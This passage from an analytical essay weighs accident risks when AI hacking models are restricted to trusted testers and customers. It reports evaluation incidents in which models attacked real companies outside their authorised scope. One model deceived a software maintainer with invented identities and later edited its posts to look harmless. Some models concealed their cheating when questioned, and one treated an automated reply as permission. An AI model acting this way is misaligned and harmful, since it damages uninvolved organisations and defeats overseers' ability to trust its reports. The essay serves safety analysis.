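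A developer can also pause before anything goes wrong. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published in August, acknowledges that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable. The company paused its largest planned training run. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that many training and testing jobs for its next model, Astra, also stayed paused until OpenAI could move them to more secure systems. In the second row of the example, pausing 15 of the 60 internal units would reduce exposure by 30, as much as closing public access altogether.

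An internal pause can delay safety research along with everything else. OpenAI tried to limit that delay by moving its safety and alignment work to the secure systems first. An internal pause also hurts a developer more than restricting customers does, because its own research stops while its competitors' continues. The developer therefore has a reason to prefer limiting users, even where an internal pause would reduce the risk more.

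## Are accidents less likely when only trusted outsiders use the model?

Limiting a model to trusted outsiders reduces the number of people who can have an accident with it, but can also make each use riskier. For example, a penetration tester may run the model for hours on a live network with most of the model's filters off. The model could then attack the wrong company's server and harm that company, even though the tester meant no harm.

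In its plans for releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI wrote that severe harm from hacking could come from malicious people using the model or from the model taking unauthorised action, and that it had to cover both. Vetting users mainly addresses the risk from malicious people.

### How trusted use differs from public use

Approved users can get the versions with the fewest safeguards, and some of them work on systems that many people depend on. The security firm Dragos tested one of OpenAI's restricted hacking models on a mock power plant in a laboratory, giving it almost no information about the site. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026), the model identified the industrial equipment by itself and found two previously unknown flaws in software that manages data from the plant's protective relays, which cut the power when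 they detect a fault. At a working plant, one wrong command could do much more damage than a break-in at an ordinary website.

Trusted users' expertise and contracts tend to reduce the risk of accidents. Penetration testers normally agree in writing which systems they may attack, so they have a legal reason to keep the model within those limits. They also tend to know which machines are too fragile to probe. OpenAI says it monitors GPT-6 Cyber for actions outside the user's authorisation, and it recommends that customers confine the model, review its actions and have a person oversee risky work. The Next Web reported that OpenAI has also been steering users of its coding tool from a mode that gives the model full access towards automatic review.

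Asking the model whether it stayed within its limits is a poor substitute for these checks. AISI found that every model it tested sometimes tried to cheat on its hacking evaluations by attempting something out of scope or explicitly forbidden. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that the models often failed to admit this when questioned afterwards.

Safety testers are the clearest example of trusted outsiders. Developers give them unfiltered models, and the testers presumably know more about containing a model than most customers do. Accidents still happened in the summer of 2026 in tests involving two of them, the security company Irregular and AISI.

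### One misconfigured test environment

After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own hacking tests for similar behaviour. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that in six of them, Claude broke into the real systems of three organisations. Claude's task was to break into a simulated machine and retrieve a hidden piece of data, in an environment that Irregular provided. Anthropic told Claude that the environment was a simulation with no internet access, but it was connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular.

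In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 couldn't reach its fictional target, which shared its name with a real company's website. It attacked the real company, took credentials and got into a database containing several hundred rows of customer-facing or other live data. In another run, Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public library that programmers download code from. The software was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. One belonged to a security company, and the model used that company's credentials to get further into the company's systems. In the sixth run, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application.

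OpenAI had a similar accident in the same environment. On 29 July, Irregular told the company that an OpenAI model had broken into a real website whose address matched a fictional target's name (OpenAI, 2026). One supplier's environment led to break-ins by models from at least two developers. Keeping the number of testers small does not protect against this kind of mistake if the testers and developers rely on the same supplier.

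Only about one in 23,500 of the runs Anthropic reviewed ended in a break-in, but the break-ins were hard to notice. The earliest dated from April, and Anthropic found them in late July, when it searched for them. It reached two of the three organisations, and neither had detected the intrusion.

Anthropic says the safeguards on its generally available models would have blocked what Claude did. That is reassuring about public use, but less so about use by trusted outsiders, because the safeguards blocked nothing when Anthropic tested Red Team Access.

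### AISI's test with the internet on

Between 25 and 28 July 2026, some of the models AISI was testing took actions against real people and organisations. AISI had connected the test to the internet because a human attacker would have internet access. Its *Incident Report* describes 122 runs with seven models on two simulated networks, with the developers' filters for hacking requests switched off. AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs (about 8%).

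In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When somebody challenged the submission, it edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer refused to approve the code. AISI found no evidence that any of the 19 actions caused real-world harm, but it says that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it.

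The average of 8% conceals large differences between the models.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| The five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |

Even the figure for Mythos 5 is uncertain, because the runs influenced one another. One agent posted public messages offering to cooperate with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind. GPT-5.6 Sol also reused a login token that another developer's model had left in public. Most of the 19 actions belonged to one sustained effort, so the nine runs are much weaker evidence than nine independent failures.

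AISI made mistakes as well. In some runs, an error in the instructions led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the task without going out of scope. The instructions listed the networks the agents were allowed to attack and several they were not, but did not cover what the agents were allowed to do on the internet. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran. Its general security monitoring raised an alert on the fourth day, and staff stopped everything within an hour.

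### Accident or misalignment?

Anthropic considers its three incidents closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, though it says the two aren't sharply distinct. It saw no sign of a model pursuing a goal of its own. The models did the tasks they were given in the exercise, but in most cases they wrongly treated real companies as part of a simulation. On this view, the incidents were accidents, and the remedy is to check the connections and state the limits clearly.

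The models' behaviour is harder to explain as an accident once they had seen signs that the targets were real. Opus 4.7 recognised in all four runs that it was attacking a real system and carried on, twice reasoning that the real company must be part of the exercise. The research model stopped once it concluded that its target was real. Both models had been given the same false instruction about internet access, so the instruction alone can't explain the difference. However, the exercises were not identical, and there were too few runs for a firm comparison.

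Mythos 5 is the most ambiguous case. Early in its reasoning, it recognized that publishing the malicious software would be wrong if the internet were real. It then concluded that the internet was simulated, partly because the systems' clocks showed 2026. If a model accepts weak evidence because doing so lets it continue with its task, its false belief comes partly from its disposition. Correcting one set of instructions would not fix that, so the developer would have to retrain the model or limit what it can access.

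One way to separate the two explanations is to correct the instructions and check whether the behaviour continues. AISI did this with GPT-6 Astra in a simulation that could not affect real systems, again with the filters off. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that the model completed a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people install) in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its runs, and the older GPT-5.5 never did. After AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only certain local systems were in scope, GPT-6 Astra still occasionally completed an attack on a target outside them.

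Unclear instructions therefore don't explain all of GPT-6 Astra's attacks. But AISI says the model may have behaved differently because it detected signs of a simulation. If it attacks only in simulations, where nobody can get hurt, the result exaggerates the danger in real use. AISI thinks the model might try the same thing outside a simulation.

In the simulation, GPT-6 Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which the two older models never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval, even when its reasoning described the reply as probably automated. A customer who leaves an agent running overnight with a similar automatic reply could give the same accidental approval.

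### Why the remedy differs for customers

Testers can reduce break-ins like those in Irregular's environment without settling whether they were accidents or misalignment, because each requires both an open connection and a model that uses it. If 1% of test runs have an accidental connection to real systems, and the model attacks something out of scope in 20% of those, a thousand runs will produce two break-ins on average. Halving either percentage would reduce that average to one.

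A more recent AISI test shows the benefit of cutting the internet connection. In December 2026, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, had taken control of a simulated company network in every completed run. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), AISI had built the network with the security company SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre had helped review its design. A configuration error still let the models start with more access than AISI intended. This time the internet was off, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. The error made the result harder to interpret but didn't harm anyone outside the test.

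A penetration tester working for a client can't isolate the model so completely, because the job requires reaching real systems. If the connection in the invented example were always open and the model behaved the same way, a thousand runs would produce 200 out-of-scope attacks instead of two. A firm can protect strangers by blocking traffic to everything except its client's network, but that network may include machines the client told the firm to leave alone. Approved customers therefore depend more on the model to respect limits than people who test it in isolation do.

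### GPT-6 Cyber and a million runs

OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Cyber improved greatly on one of its internal tests, which gives a model a hacking task and the opportunity to exploit a service outside its authorised scope. GPT-6 Cyber went out of scope in 0.07% of runs, compared with 5.51% for GPT-5.6-Cyber, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams*.

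A million comparable runs at the new rate would still produce about 700 cases, down from about 55,000. An access programme could reach a million runs in ten weeks if 2,000 professionals each started ten runs every working day.

The figure of 700 is only for runs without the safety instructions that OpenAI adds when it deploys the model. With those instructions, GPT-6 Cyber stayed in scope in every run. But a finite test can't establish that the true failure rate is zero. If OpenAI had tested 1,500 runs and seen no failures, for example, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 0.2%, or 2,000 cases in a million.

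The test may also make the model look more careful than it is. The Vanguard USA reports that OpenAI's training for GPT-6 Cyber included a simulation designed to mimic the Hugging Face incident. A model can learn to behave well in situations that resemble its training without becoming equally careful elsewhere.

GPT-6 Astra, the model GPT-6 Cyber is based on, has performed very differently in different tests. OpenAI reported at launch that Astra never went beyond its authorised target in a new test inspired by the Hugging Face incident, while GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its target 48% of the time. In AISI's simulation, Astra did worse than Sol.

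| Test | What counted | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's hacking evaluations | Attempting something out of scope or forbidden | 12.6% | No figure |
| AISI's live-internet test | Taking an unsanctioned action | 3% | No figure |
| AISI's simulation | Completing a supply-chain attack | 6.3% | 29.2% |
| OpenAI's scope test | Going beyond the authorised target | 48% | 0% |

GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of going out of scope ranges from 3% to 48% across tests. The tests counted different things and probably differed in how strongly they encouraged this behavior, so none of these numbers is the model's general rate. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) acknowledges that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

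The estimate of 700 cases could be too low or too high for real customers. Their work might give the model opportunities to go out of scope that OpenAI's test did not include. But the test deliberately put an out-of-scope service within reach, and many ordinary jobs may not have one. Many out-of-scope actions would also do little damage, such as scanning the wrong machine in a client's office.

### From testers to customers

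AISI stresses that the public cannot buy the models in the configurations it tested, and OpenAI makes a similar point about its own incidents. Approved customers fall between the public and the testers. Those at the upper tiers can use a model that performs advanced attacks, and they run it on networks of real machines. Unlike the models in Irregular's tests, a customer's model should have accurate information about where it is. A customer is also less likely to set an impossible task, and usually has a client who will complain if something breaks. AISI's report lists "privileged-access" settings among those where a capable agent could cause harm by exceeding its authority.

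AISI saw no clear indication of similar activity outside testing, but this is only weak evidence that approved customers are safe. Anthropic found its own incidents by searching a large archive of transcripts, and a developer may not have transcripts for every customer. A security firm whose agent enters the wrong system also has reasons to settle the matter privately with its client, while a public body such as AISI has more reason to publish what went wrong.

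The programmes may also have been too small for a serious accident to be likely yet. If approved customers had completed 10,000 runs, with the same rate of break-ins as Anthropic found in its tests, there would be about a 65% chance of no break-ins. Developers could provide much better evidence by publishing how many runs approved customers complete and how many of those go out of scope. OpenAI already monitors GPT-6 Cyber for out-of-scope actions.
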